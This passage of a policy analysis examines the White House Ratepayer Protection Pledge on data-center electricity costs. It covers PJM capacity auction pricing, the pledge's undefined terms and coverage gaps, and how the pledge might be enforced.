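The promises on power supply, wires and rates are means to an end, which the White House text describes as protecting consumers "from price hikes". The text doesn't explain why paying those costs would be enough, but the reasoning seems to run like this:

1. The companies pay for the power plants their data centers need.
2. The companies pay for the wires and substations their data centers need.
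3. Data centers don't raise any other cost that households pay.
4. Therefore, data centers don't raise household bills.

The argument is valid, and the statements about plants and wires would be true if the companies strictly kept their commitments. But the argument also depends on an assumption the pledge never mentions, that data centers raise no other cost. That assumption is wrong wherever households get their power through a market where large new buyers can push up prices.

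### How new demand raises the price for everyone

In a capacity auction, power plant owners offer capacity at a price they choose, and the grid operator accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough to meet the highest demand it expects, plus a reserve. In the simplest version, the most expensive accepted offer sets the price that every accepted plant receives. A small amount of extra demand can therefore raise the price for every buyer.

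Suppose existing customers need 100,000 MW and the price is $100 per MW-day, which means a supplier receives $100 for keeping one megawatt available for one day. New data centers then add 2,000 MW of demand, so the operator has to accept more expensive offers and the price rises to $300 per MW-day.

data centers: 2,000 MW × $300 × 365 days = $219 million a year

everyone else: 100,000 MW × ($300 − $100) × 365 days = $7.3 billion more a year

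The data centers pay the market price for every megawatt they use, but other customers' costs still rise by 33 times the data centers' bill. The $7.3 billion goes to power plant owners who were mostly willing to run their plants for less. None of it pays for plants or wires that the data centers need, so the promises to pay for those don't cover it.

Some customers would avoid the increase because their suppliers own plants or have long-term contracts at fixed prices. If this applied to half of the 100,000 MW, the extra cost would be $3.65 billion. High prices should also attract new plants, which would bring the price down, but customers would pay the higher price until those plants opened.

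If the data centers brought enough new supply, including a reserve, the price could stay at $100. That supply would have to be on the same grid, dependable at peak demand and ready by the time the grid operator counted the new demand. PJM's market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, has proposed that new data centers bring their own supply. According to the American Public Power Association, the monitor expects this rule to limit or eliminate the effect of uncertain data center forecasts on other customers. The effect of data centers already on the grid would remain.

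Energy prices work much the same way, hour by hour. Energy made up 60% of PJM's wholesale costs in 2025 and capacity about 16%, Utility Dive reported. A new plant that runs only at peak demand could hold down the capacity price while the data center pushed up energy prices the rest of the year.

Even a data center with its own gas plant and no grid connection would buy fuel that utilities also need. If such purchases raised the price of gas by 50 cents per million British thermal units (Btu), a utility plant that burns 7 million Btu per megawatt-hour would spend $3.50 more to generate each megawatt-hour. A household that used 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year, all generated from gas, would pay $35 more annually.

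### Capacity prices in PJM

PJM's capacity prices have risen sharply, and a temporary cap has kept them from rising further. The table uses prices and totals from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The prices without a cap are PJM simulations reported in OPIS's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Clears at Price Cap for Third Time*. The last column gives the market monitor's estimates of how much data centers added. Each supply year starts in June.

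| Supply year | Price per MW-day | Simulated price without the cap | Auction total | Amount added by data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | No cap | $2.2 billion | No estimate |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | No cap | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $388.57 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $529.80 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $554.72 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion |

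The 2024/25 auction is a misleading baseline because its price was unusually low. Capacity for 2018/19 cost $164.77 per MW-day. The latest price is about twice that, but 11 times the 2024/25 price.

The cap came from an agreement between PJM and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro. The monitor estimates that the cap saved buyers $13.1 billion in its first two auctions, according to Utility Dive. But PJM acknowledges that a cap can also reduce investment in new plants, which customers need for prices to fall permanently.

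High prices have attracted little new supply so far. Of the 138,318 MW that PJM bought in July 2026 for 2028/29, only 525 MW came from new plants and uprates. PJM fell 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement, which leaves it with a thinner reserve but doesn't make blackouts certain. Investors hesitate because they don't know how fast data center demand will grow or how PJM will change its market rules, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJMs Capacity Market* (2026). Ryan Augsburger, president of the Ohio Manufacturers' Association, complained after the previous auction that customers were "overpaying the same legacy plants", Utility Dive reported.

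These totals differ from the increase in people's bills because, as PJM (2026) noted, customers whose suppliers have their own plants or separate contracts don't pay the auction price. Auction prices affect bills most directly in states where utilities have sold their plants and buy power for households that haven't chosen another supplier. Around Chicago, the residential rate for that power rose by 3 cents to about 10 cents per kWh on June 1, 2025. The Regulatory Assistance Project (RAP), which advises energy regulators, attributes most of this increase to the 2025/26 auction and puts the cost at roughly $100 to $200 a year for most households.

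### How much of the increase data centers caused

To estimate data centers' effect, the monitor recalculates each auction without their demand in the forecast and compares the result with the actual total. For 2028/29, the difference was $6.3 billion. Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026) gives this as 38% of the total, while Carrier Management (2026) describes it as an increase of more than 60%. Both are correct, because $6.3 billion is 38% of the actual $16.4 billion and 62% of the about $10.1 billion the auction would have cost without data centers. Over four auctions, the monitor attributes $29.4 billion to data centers, or 46% of all capacity charges.

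Data centers pay part of this, because they buy capacity too. In the earlier example, the same method would attribute $7.52 billion to the new data centers, including the $219 million that they themselves pay.

The cap also affects the estimates because it lowers the actual price but may not affect the price recalculated without data centers, which would shrink the gap between them. That probably explains much of why the monitor's figure fell from $9.3 billion to $6.3 billion while data center demand kept growing.

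A more basic objection to blaming data centers is that removing the same amount of demand from air conditioners would lower the price about as much, so the monitor's method could make any large group of customers look responsible. The best reply is that data centers account for nearly all of the forecast growth in demand. Between the auctions for 2026/27 and 2027/28, PJM's forecast of peak demand rose by about 5,250 MW, and PJM (2025) attributed nearly 5,100 MW of that to data centers.

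RAP still cautions against blaming data centers alone. For years, new plants in PJM have faced slow permitting and long waits to connect to the grid. PJM's quick changes to its capacity rules also led to disputes and delayed auctions, and left customers and power companies less able to respond to high prices. RAP says the price jumped because demand was growing just when extra supply had become very expensive. If new plants could have opened quickly, the same data centers would have raised the price much less.

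Many of the data centers behind the increase don't exist yet. In January 2026, the monitor estimated that forecasts of future data centers had raised prices by 61% in the latest auction, and existing and committed ones by only 4%, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026). This is a problem for the pledge because a company can pay for a plant that serves its data center, but if nobody builds the data center, there may be no one to charge for the higher price that its forecast demand caused. The monitor has called the effect of the auctions through May 2028 irreversible.

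Data centers account for a smaller share of PJM's total wholesale costs than of its capacity costs. The monitor put their share at 9% of the $56.7 billion total so far in 2026, or about $5.1 billion (Howland 2026, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*). Total costs had risen 46%.

Joseph Bowring, the monitor's president, told Utility Dive that the companies cannot meet the pledge in PJM under its current rules. He wants PJM to hold separate auctions, with 15-year contracts, for data centers that can't arrange their own supply, so that their demand no longer affects the price everyone else pays.

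### The power purchase that governors and the White House requested

The emergency auction that the administration and governors requested on January 16, 2026, resembles Bowring's proposal in some ways. The governors of PJM's 13 states and the White House's National Energy Dominance Council set out principles for dealing with the shortage, and PJM says its plan, the Reliability Backstop Procurement, is consistent with them. PJM would buy capacity once, under contracts of up to 15 years, and assign the cost to the growth in large loads.

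PJM had planned to accept offers from September 30 to October 21, but on September 29 FERC suspended the plan for five months. PJM (2026) said FERC had "largely accepted" the proposal, but Howland (2026), in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*, called the approval partial and reported that FERC was mainly concerned about who would pay. Nine days later, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026) urged PJM to make large new users pay for the generation and infrastructure that serve them.

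PJM filed an amended version on October 29. If FERC approves it, PJM will take offers from March 1 to March 28, 2027, and publish the results on May 10. The average price can't exceed $555 per MW-day, almost exactly the simulated price for 2028/29 without the cap. PJM will buy less if data centers have already signed qualifying contracts directly with new suppliers. It began helping data centers arrange these contracts in June.

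The purchase may turn out to be small. It was originally meant to fill the whole gap of about 6,800 MW, but utilities have since lowered their forecasts for large loads. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think PJM might need only 630 MW, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. At the maximum price, the yearly cost would fall from about $1.4 billion to $128 million:

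6,831 MW × $555 × 365 days = $1.38 billion

630 MW × $555 × 365 days = $128 million

The lower forecasts don't change what customers owe from the July auction. They might not have changed the auction price much either, because the market would still have been 630 MW short and the price would probably have reached the cap.

Even with the amendments, PJM would charge the utilities and suppliers that buy power in its zones, rather than billing data centers directly. It would divide the cost among the zones according to their growth in large loads. If a state let its utility spread that charge across all customers, households would pay for some of the power bought for data centers. PJM said in August that the plan's success depended on states preventing such cost shifts (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). Maryland's consumer advocate estimated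 that the original plan could expose customers to as much as $562 million in long-term costs (Azhar, 2026, *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*).

The plan also leaves data centers in the forecast for the regular auctions, where their demand can still raise the price for everyone. The next auction, for 2029/30, is due on December 9, 2026, and is the last of the four that the cap covers. In November, the monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM to delay it until PJM removed data centers from the forecast, warning of billions of dollars in unnecessary costs (Howland, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*, 2026). Advocates from Maryland and four other states have also asked FERC to postpone the auction. PJM wants to go ahead, citing the cap and the disruption a delay would cause (Focal News, *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction*,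 2026).

### How new demand can lower bills

The companies' best argument, which they made to the senators in January, is that large customers help pay for the existing grid. Suppose a utility has $1 billion a year in fixed grid costs and sells 10 TWh. A data center then adds 2.5 TWh without requiring new equipment.

before: $1 billion ÷ 10 TWh = 10 cents per kWh

after: $1 billion ÷ 12.5 TWh = 8 cents per kWh

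A household that uses 10,000 kWh a year would pay $800 toward fixed costs instead of $1,000. The data center would pay $200 million of the fixed costs that other customers used to pay.

The saving shrinks if the utility has to build new infrastructure. If that adds $250 million a year in fixed costs, the average returns to 10 cents per kWh, and if it adds more, other customers pay more than before. The saving also shrinks if the data center gets a discount. If it pays 4 cents per kWh toward fixed costs, it contributes $100 million, and everyone else pays 9 cents. Large data centers connect to the high-voltage system, so they would normally contribute little toward the local poles and wires that make up part of a household's bill.

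Both effects can happen at once. Suppose this utility's existing customers need 2,000 MW at the peak and buy all of it at auction. If data centers across the region raise the capacity price by $200 per MW-day, those customers pay $146 million more for capacity:

2,000 MW × $200 × 365 days = $146 million

They still save $54 million overall, because the data center now covers $200 million of their grid costs. But customers of a similar neighboring utility with no data center pay the same extra $146 million and have no offsetting savings. Higher capacity prices can spread across a whole region, while much of the benefit of sharing fixed costs stays with the utility that has the new customer.

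Where one company owns both the power plants and the wires and doesn't rely on a capacity auction, customers have more protection from market prices. Their bills are then more likely to depend on how fixed costs are spread. The danger is that the utility builds too much. RAP points to the 1980s, when much of the country suffered after utilities prepared for growth that never came.

### What past prices and forecasts show

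The study by Lawrence Berkeley and the consultancy Brattle that Google cited to the senators is evidence that growth in electricity demand doesn't always raise bills. It is much weaker evidence about a region that is short of power plants, and it covers 2019 to 2024, before the jump in PJM's capacity prices reached bills in June 2025.

Comparing states also makes it hard to separate cause from effect, because companies that use a lot of electricity often choose places where it is cheap. And an average price can fall without anyone's rate falling. If customers who use 10 TWh pay 15 cents per kWh and a data center adds 2.5 TWh at 8 cents, the average drops to 13.6 cents, but the original customers still pay 15 cents.

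The consultancy ICF is less optimistic, forecasting that growing electricity demand could raise monthly bills by 15% to 40% by 2030, according to Boak (2026), in *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills*. A $150 bill would rise to between $172.50 and $210. Boak's report doesn't give ICF's starting year, its assumptions about new power plants, or whether the increase includes inflation. If the starting year is 2026, bills would rise by about 3.6% to 8.8% a year. Electricity prices had risen 6.3% in the year before the pledge, so the lower end would be a slowdown.

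The forecast covers all electricity demand, including factories, homes and electric cars as well as data centers, so it can't show how much the pledge would help. To show that, ICF would have to compare two futures with the same data centers, one in which the companies kept their promises and one in which they didn't.

### What "full cost" could mean

The pledge commits companies to paying the "full cost" of new supply, but it doesn't define the term. Economists and regulators measure cost in several ways:

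- Average cost is the total cost of serving everyone divided by the electricity they use.
- Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit.
- Incremental cost is the total cost with a new customer minus the total cost without it.

Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year, including fuel, to supply 10 TWh. A data center adds 2.5 TWh and requires another $400 million a year, with $100 million for fuel and $300 million for new plants and wires. Once the plants and wires are in place, supplying one more kilowatt-hour costs only the fuel, or 4 cents.

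| What the data center pays | Rate per kWh | Data center's payment | Other customers' payment | Other customers' rate per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost | 4 cents | $100 million | $1.3 billion | 13 cents |
| Average cost | 11.2 cents | $280 million | $1.12 billion | 11.2 cents |
| Incremental cost | 16 cents | $400 million | $1 billion | 10 cents |

Other customers paid 10 cents before the data center arrived, so their bills stay the same only in the last row. The marginal figure would be much higher if the utility had no spare capacity, because supplying one more kilowatt-hour would then require a more expensive plant or new construction.

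The pledge's wording fits incremental cost best, since the companies promised to pay the full cost of "those resources", meaning the new supply for their data centers. But utilities usually set rates from average costs. A company that pays a standard rate can truthfully say it pays its full cost, measured by average cost, even if the rate covers only $280 million of the $400 million in costs it adds.

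Incremental cost also depends on whose costs one counts. In the capacity auction example, the additional 2,000 MW cost at most $219 million to supply, and the data centers paid that much, but the total that all buyers paid rose by $7.52 billion. To cover that increase, the data centers would have to pay $10,300 per MW-day, more than 34 times the auction price. Companies would probably refuse, and the charge would be strange because most of the money would compensate other customers for higher payments to existing plants. A separate auction would avoid the problem more cheaply by keeping the data centers from raising the price.

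Trump (2026), in *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation*, also declared that companies must pay the "full cost of the energy and infrastructure" their data centers need, without defining the phrase either. Even paying incremental cost would not lower other customers' bills, which the pledge also promises to do in the long term. In the table, their rate stays at exactly 10 cents. Lowering it to 9 cents would require the data center to pay $500 million a year, $100 million more than it costs to serve.

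## Which data centers, customers and dates the text covers

Companies need to know which of their data centers the promise covers, and from when, but the White House text has no start date, deadline, end date or minimum data center size. The only date attached to the promise is in Trump's proclamation, which records that seven companies accepted the terms on March 4, 2026.

The pledge sets no minimum size for a data center. The companies promised to negotiate separate rates "wherever they build data centers", which, read literally, includes a 2 MW server building. But the Ohio, Oregon and Minnesota tariffs start at between 20 and 100 MW, so a company with a site below the threshold in its state would have no separate rate to accept. Companies will probably not apply the pledge to their smallest sites, which is sensible, but each can choose its own cutoff.

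The missing end date matters more, because a company can cover its costs over the life of a contract and still leave other customers paying in the early years. In Michigan, regulators told the utility DTE to confirm that payments from a planned data center in Saline Township would cover the costs of serving it. DTE replied that the customer's "aggregate revenues" would cover them. The Michigan Attorney General (2026) warned that this wording might let DTE make existing customers subsidize the data center in the near term.

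Suppose a data center costs $300 million a year to serve under a 19-year contract. It pays $200 million a year for the first five years and $350 million a year after that:

cost: 19 × $300 million = $5.7 billion

payments: (5 × $200 million) + (14 × $350 million) = $5.9 billion

The data center more than covers its cost in total, but other customers must pay $100 million a year for the first five years. The White House fact sheet promises protection "now and in the long run", which would rule this out, but the pledge itself doesn't include the word "now".

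### What counts as "new energy demands"

The first commitment covers only "new energy demands", and the size of that promise depends on what a company counts as new. Suppose a signatory had four sites on March 4, 2026:

- a finished data center that used 200 MW
- a newer one that used 200 MW and would grow to 500 MW
- a 600 MW campus under construction
- a 400 MW campus that existed only as a plan

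| Reading of "new" | New supply the company owes |
|---|---|
| Sites not yet begun | 400 MW |
| Sites that open after the signing | 1,000 MW |
| All demand above the level on the day of signing | 1,300 MW |
| All demand, as in the proclamation, which omits "new" | 1,700 MW |

Supporters of the pledge have differed in how they describe which data centers it covers. At the signing, the president's AI adviser, David Sacks, said that "new data centers" would not raise prices, according to the White House. NetChoice, a trade group, used the same phrase in *Tech Signs the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge*. Power Magazine wrote that the pledge might require new supply to keep up with "the growth of their facilities", which would include expansions. In July, EPA (2026) described a commitment to supply "all of the energy needed to power their facilities", with no exception for existing ones.

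Abe Silverman, a research scholar at Johns Hopkins University, saw a similar range of possible meanings. He wrote, as quoted by Latitude Media, that the pledge might be meant to put ratepayers where they would have been without the data center boom, or might exempt existing data centers, "with plenty of options in between".

The 1,300 MW reading fits the pledge best, because the companies promised supply for new demands and didn't limit that promise to new buildings. It also makes the most sense for the grid, because a half-built campus will need as much extra power when it opens as one that hasn't been started.

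That reading still doesn't settle how to count closures. If a company shuts a 300 MW data center in Oregon and opens a 500 MW one in Virginia, its national demand grows by only 200 MW. Virginia's grid has to supply all 500 MW, so a company that added supply only for the net increase would leave 300 MW of new demand there without new supply.

The limit to new demand doesn't apply in the same way to the other commitments. In the second, "new" describes the grid upgrades, so the commitment would cover a ten-year-old data center that needs a larger substation. The third covers power and equipment "brought online" for the companies' data centers, which seems to exclude plants and lines that were already serving them.

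### When the builder, the tenant and the user are different companies

Technology companies often rent data centers, but the pledge doesn't mention leases. OpenAI's flagship campus in Abilene, Texas, involves at least four companies. Crusoe is the developer, Oracle leases the buildings and runs the cloud service, and OpenAI uses the computing power, according to Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*. Lancium, which specializes in connecting very large power users to the grid, has presented the campus's 1,200 MW connection as its own project.

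Oracle and OpenAI signed the pledge in March. The White House's *Data centers pay their way. Ratepayers pay theirs* lists Crusoe and the local wires company, AEP Texas, as later supporters, but not Lancium. Neither Cleanview's profile nor Oracle's *Stargate Data Centers* (2025) names the company that buys the campus's grid power.

At Abilene, different phrases in the pledge fit different companies. The promise to supply "their new energy demands" fits OpenAI and Oracle, whose computing creates the demand. The promise to negotiate rates "wherever they build data centers" better fits Crusoe, the builder. If only the builder had to act, OpenAI's signature would add very little there, but if every signatory had to act, each could assume that another was paying.

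The power contracts are easier to trace in Saline Township, where Related Digital is developing a 1,383 MW campus with Oracle for OpenAI. The customer on DTE's contracts is Green Chile Ventures LLC, an Oracle subsidiary, according to the Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center with conditions* (2025). Oracle, OpenAI and DTE have joined the pledge, but Related Digital isn't on the White House list.

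Oracle signed the pledge, but its subsidiary Green Chile owes the money to DTE. The pledge doesn't say whether a parent company must pay if its subsidiary cannot. Michigan's regulators had addressed that risk eleven weeks before the pledge by making DTE responsible for any costs it can't recover from Green Chile. This protects other customers whether or not Oracle pays its subsidiary's debts.

The White House tried to close the gap for developers in July by adding new signers, including 28 developers, according to NOTUS's *Trump Expands His Ratepayer Pledge With Republican Governors, Utilities*. Many leases will still involve a developer that hasn't signed. Hut 8, which isn't on the list, leased out a Texas site in May for at least $9.8 billion over 15 years and declined to name the tenant, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026). Unless the tenant identifies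 itself, people who live nearby can't tell whether the pledge applies to the site, which is approved for up to 1 GW.

A bill in Congress would settle the question by regulating power contracts. Its sponsor, Representative Gabe Evans, said it "codifies" the pledge, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands*. But unlike the pledge, the committee text, the U.S. House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026), covers only customers that request or sign a power contract after the law takes effect, for data centers with a peak demand of at least 100 MW at one site.

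Under that definition, it wouldn't matter who owned the building or used the computers. At Saline, the customer would be Green Chile, but the law wouldn't cover its existing contracts because they predate it.

### Households, shops and factories

The pledge names the people it protects in several ways, and they are not the same people.

| Wording | Where it appears | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|
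| "American consumers" | The main promise | Households, and businesses if a consumer is anyone who uses electricity |
| "the ordinary household" | The promise to pay for wires | Households only |
| "all ratepayers" | The reason given for that promise | Households, shops and factories |
| "the American people" | The reason given for separate rates | Households, and perhaps small businesses |
| "household electricity costs" | The proclamation's guarantee | Households only |

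"American consumers" could mean everyone who buys electricity or only households. The introduction supports the broader reading, since it states that the boom should benefit "all American households and businesses". The narrower reading is supported by the only promise that mentions a particular group of customers, which is households, and by Sacks's reference to "residential consumers" at the signing.

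By July, the official description had broadened. In the White House's *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026), the goal was to avoid raising bills for "American households and businesses". Vantage Data Centers (2026) promised to protect households, small businesses and local communities, which leaves out large factories. A Florida law signed in May covers nearly the same groups. Governor Ron DeSantis said it would protect residential and small-business customers, according to *Trump promises cheaper power from data centers* (Boak and Daly, 2026).

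Under one rule in the earlier $600 million example, households owed nothing for the upgrade while other businesses owed $285 million. The proclamation's guarantee would hold in that case, although those businesses might pass some of the cost on to households through higher prices.

An average increase can hide differences between groups of customers. In North Carolina, Duke Energy described a proposed settlement as an average increase of 3.7% a year for two years, or about 7.5% in total. The state attorney general's office said residential customers would pay about 9.5% more (McLaughlin, 2026, *NC leaders push Duke Energy to make federal data center pledge legally*). The settlement covers much more than data centers, but it shows why a promise about "consumers" has to specify which customers it means.

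Even "household" is imprecise, because a family whose landlord pays for electricity through one meter for the whole building may count as part of a commercial account.

### Four years without the new plant

Companies can often build a data center faster than anyone can build its power supply. Workers began clearing land at Abilene in June 2024, and the first 200 MW was running by September 2025, 15 months later. Oracle said OpenAI's computing started there less than a year after groundbreaking.

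Crusoe ordered ten gas turbines for its projects in December 2024 and began clearing land for the Abilene power plant that month. Cleanview estimated from satellite images that Crusoe finished the first 360 MW in January 2026, after 13 months, which is fast for a power plant. By then the data center had already been running for about four months, with a connection to the Texas grid. Some turbines may have started before the last one was ready.

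Crusoe's schedule isn't a good guide to how long other buyers will wait for turbines. Other kinds of supply take much longer. The added nuclear output at Calvert Cliffs, for example, is due four to six years after Amazon signed its contract. Grid work can also delay a finished plant's full output, as PJM warned it might at the Crane reactor.

Suppose a 1,000 MW campus opens at the start of 2027 and its new power plant opens at the start of 2031. If the campus runs at full power throughout, it takes this much from existing supply:

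1,000 MW × 4 years = 4,000 MW-years

That is about 35 TWh. If the campus grew in equal steps, from 250 MW in the first year to 1,000 MW in the fourth, the total would be 2,500 MW-years, or about 22 TWh. Either way, other customers could face higher market prices until the plant opened.

A 1,000 MW plant wouldn't make up for those years afterward, because it would only match what the campus is using by then. If the company built a 1,200 MW plant instead, the extra 200 MW would take 20 years, until 2051, to return 4,000 MW-years to the grid.

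It would be hard to show that this company had broken the pledge, because it promised to build, bring or buy new supply without a deadline. In 2029 it could point to a plant under construction, and if the plant ran late, it could point to a revised schedule.

The best argument against the company is that it also agreed to protect consumers "from price hikes", without exception for the first four years. This is reasonable, but someone would have to show that this campus had raised prices, which is much harder than showing that a plant had missed its opening date.

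A company could shorten the gap by opening its campus in stages as new supply arrived, or by using temporary generators. Batteries can help at peak times, but they have to be charged from other power plants. According to Energy-Storage.news' *Michigan approves 1,332MW of BESS with 332MW supporting Oracle data centre*, Green Chile is due to pay for 1,383 MW of batteries at Saline, and regulators initially approved 332 MW, or 24%, of that.

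### The case for leaving the terms open

A single national rule would work badly in some places. Perkins Coie noted that PJM and Texas regulators were already writing their own rules for large data centers when the companies signed. Jeff Dennis, executive director of the Electricity Customer Alliance, told NOTUS that utilities also disagree about whether customers may buy power directly from the market. A deadline that a company could meet in Texas by ordering gas engines might be impossible to meet in a state where it has to wait for the utility to build.

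Strict deadlines could also do harm. If every plant had to open before its data center, companies would favor whatever they could install fastest, probably gas, over a reactor upgrade that takes five years. Some plants would end up without a customer. Brookings, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that as much as half of the large data center capacity announced for 2026 might never be built. A utility that waits for a firm contract before building protects its other customers from paying for an unused plant, though waiting lengthens the gap between the data center's opening and the plant's.

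These are good reasons to let states and companies negotiate thresholds, contract lengths and opening dates. But the pledge also leaves out a baseline date and a rule for leased sites, and neither depends on local conditions. The companies could have agreed to count all growth after March 4, 2026, and to make the tenant pay whenever a developer didn't, while leaving the rest to each project's contract.

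## Who could enforce the pledge

The pledge has no clause on breaches and sets no penalty for a company that interprets every undefined term in its own favor or stops paying. It also gives nobody the power to investigate a breach. Anyone who wanted to enforce it would need to rely on some other source of law or find a way to impose consequences on a company that breaks its promise.

### What the proclamation does in law

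The two numbered clauses of Trump's proclamation only declare a policy and record the companies' acceptance. They create no duty for a company, no penalty and no role for an agency, although the proclamation looks more official than the pledge, partly because it appeared in the Federal Register.

According to the White House text, companies "must pay for the full cost" of the energy and infrastructure their data centers need. That sentence is in the introduction, where a president explains his reasons, not in the clauses that follow "do hereby proclaim". A president also needs authority from the Constitution or a statute to impose a duty on a private company, and Trump didn't name a statute.

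An agency can still cite a national policy as a reason for an action already within its power. FERC came close to this in June, when it mentioned the proclamation in its order to PJM. FERC's authority came from the Federal Power Act, so it could have issued the same order without the pledge. A later president could also withdraw the proclamation. Perkins Coie concluded that the main ways to enforce the pledge are "reputational and political".

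### Suing over a broken promise

The pledge may not be enforceable as a contract, even though the companies "agree" to protect consumers. An American court normally enforces a promise only if its terms are reasonably definite and the other side gave something in exchange. The pledge doesn't offer the companies anything. A plaintiff could argue that they received faster permits or political support in return, but would need evidence of a trade. Some terms may also be too indefinite, because a judge can't order a company to add capacity "where possible" without first deciding what that means.

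Courts sometimes enforce a promise even if the promisor got nothing in return, provided someone reasonably relied on it and lost money. A utility that built a $600 million upgrade because a signatory had promised to pay might have such a claim. The company would reply that a careful utility asks for a signed contract and collateral before it builds.

A household would have a harder case. It isn't a party to the pledge, so it would have to show that the companies meant to give households a right to sue, which is more than meaning to help them. It would also have to prove its loss. Suppose higher capacity prices add $150 a year to a household's bill, data centers caused half of that, and one signatory accounts for a tenth of data center demand:

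$150 × 50% × 10% = $7.50 a year

A class action for two million households would raise the claim to $15 million a year, but the company could dispute both percentages. It could also invoke the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts usually refuse to award damages that would effectively replace a rate regulators have approved.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices even without a contract, and state attorneys general enforce similar state consumer-protection laws. The FTC has used this power against companies that broke their privacy promises to users. It normally has to show that a company was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. That could be harder to show for the pledge, because households don't choose whether a data center opens nearby the way they might choose an app for its privacy policy.

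The companies would probably add that they were speaking about public policy, which the First Amendment protects more strongly than advertising. That defense might not succeed everywhere. In *Kasky v. Nike*, California's Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech. The two sides settled before trial, so the case shows only that a court may let such a claim proceed.

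The word "guarantee" would help a plaintiff most, but it comes from Trump's proclamation, not the text the companies signed. A plaintiff would have a stronger case if a company had made a specific false statement about the past, such as claiming it had paid for a substation that other customers were paying for.

### Turning a promise into a condition

State utility commissions have a clearer way to enforce the pledge, because they can make payment a condition of approving a rate. On March 6, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) called the pledge "vague and insufficient" when it published a letter from four Democratic senators to the commissions' national association. The senators wanted commissions to reject any rate filing that forces other customers to subsidize data centers.

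When a utility asks for approval of a data center's contract or tariff, the commission can require, for example, that the data center pay the whole cost of a new line. The legal duty usually falls on the utility, because the commission regulates it, and the utility enforces the contract against the data center. In the Saline Township case, Michigan's regulators similarly made DTE responsible for any costs it can't recover from Oracle's subsidiary. In North Carolina, state leaders have pressed Duke Energy to give the pledge legal force.

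To impose such a condition, a commission needs a case before it, a state law broad enough to allow the condition, and evidence of what it costs to serve the data center. It doesn't need the pledge; Ohio's commission adopted its data center tariff eight months before the companies signed.

Even a strict commission can't control every cost. Abe Silverman, a Johns Hopkins scholar, told Latitude Media that no state can fully protect itself from higher market prices. He expects any solution to come from "bold state leaders" but also thinks PJM and FERC will have to act, because they control the markets that states can't.

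A state can also make benefits such as tax exemptions conditional on these promises. In June, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, announced development standards under which data centers would pay the full cost of new generation built for them. Brookings reported that his administration wants to tie the state's sales tax exemption for data centers to certification under those standards. The exemption could cost Pennsylvania more than $517 million a year by fiscal year 2030–31. Under that plan, a company that failed to qualify would not get the exemption, and no one would have to prove that it had raised a household's bill.

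Senator Adam Schiff has proposed a similar trade at the federal level. His Energy Cost Fairness and Reliability Act would require large users to meet terms like the pledge's to get priority in connecting to the grid.

### Whether a voluntary promise helps

Critics of the pledge agree that it lacks force but disagree about the remedy. Travis Fisher of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compared the pledge and a related House bill to offering "thoughts and prayers". He supports the goal but doubts that either measure will change what utilities or regulators do. Like R Street, he wants more competition in electricity rather than stricter regulation. Nick Zenkin, an analyst at Latitude Media's research arm, said that "real teeth could come from FERC or Congress."

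The pledge's defenders mostly concede that it isn't binding. The Regulatory Assistance Project wrote that the pledge doesn't directly change state or federal policy, but called it a "constructive signpost" for people negotiating over data centers. In another article for the group, a former Maryland utility commissioner wrote that the "heavy lifting" would fall to state regulators. Perkins Coie expects the pledge to become a benchmark in cases about dividing costs, even for companies that haven't signed it.

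A consumer advocate could use the pledge as a benchmark in a hearing. If a signatory asked for a tariff under which it would pay for only 60% of the generating capacity it reserves, the advocate could ask the company's witness how that fits with its promise to pay whether or not it uses the power. The commission couldn't punish the company for the inconsistency, but it could give less weight to the company's claim that a stricter tariff is unreasonable. If a company that hadn't signed asked for the same tariff, the advocate could point out that its largest competitors had accepted the principle.

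The pledge would help much less in an argument about numbers. A company that wants an 80% minimum payment instead of 90% can cite the pledge as easily as its opponents can, because the text has no percentage. Regulators in Oregon and Wisconsin spent much of their effort on such numbers, so the pledge will probably be most useful in states that don't yet have special rates for data centers.

David Klaus and Mark MacCarthy, who wrote the Brookings commentary, are more hopeful. They think the companies wanted to make it politically safe for officials to protect ratepayers while still supporting AI. They want state legislatures to pass laws and commissions to carry them out, and they suggest a model tariff that could guide commissions in dividing costs, which would supply some of the detail the pledge lacks. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, which says that donations didn't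 influence the article. Binding state rules wouldn't obviously benefit those donors.

There is little evidence so far that the pledge has changed what companies pay. By July, Latitude Media's analysts had counted 25 utilities with large-load tariffs in place or proposed. They found that the pledge's framework largely reflects those tariffs, which many utilities had begun to seek before the companies made the pledge.

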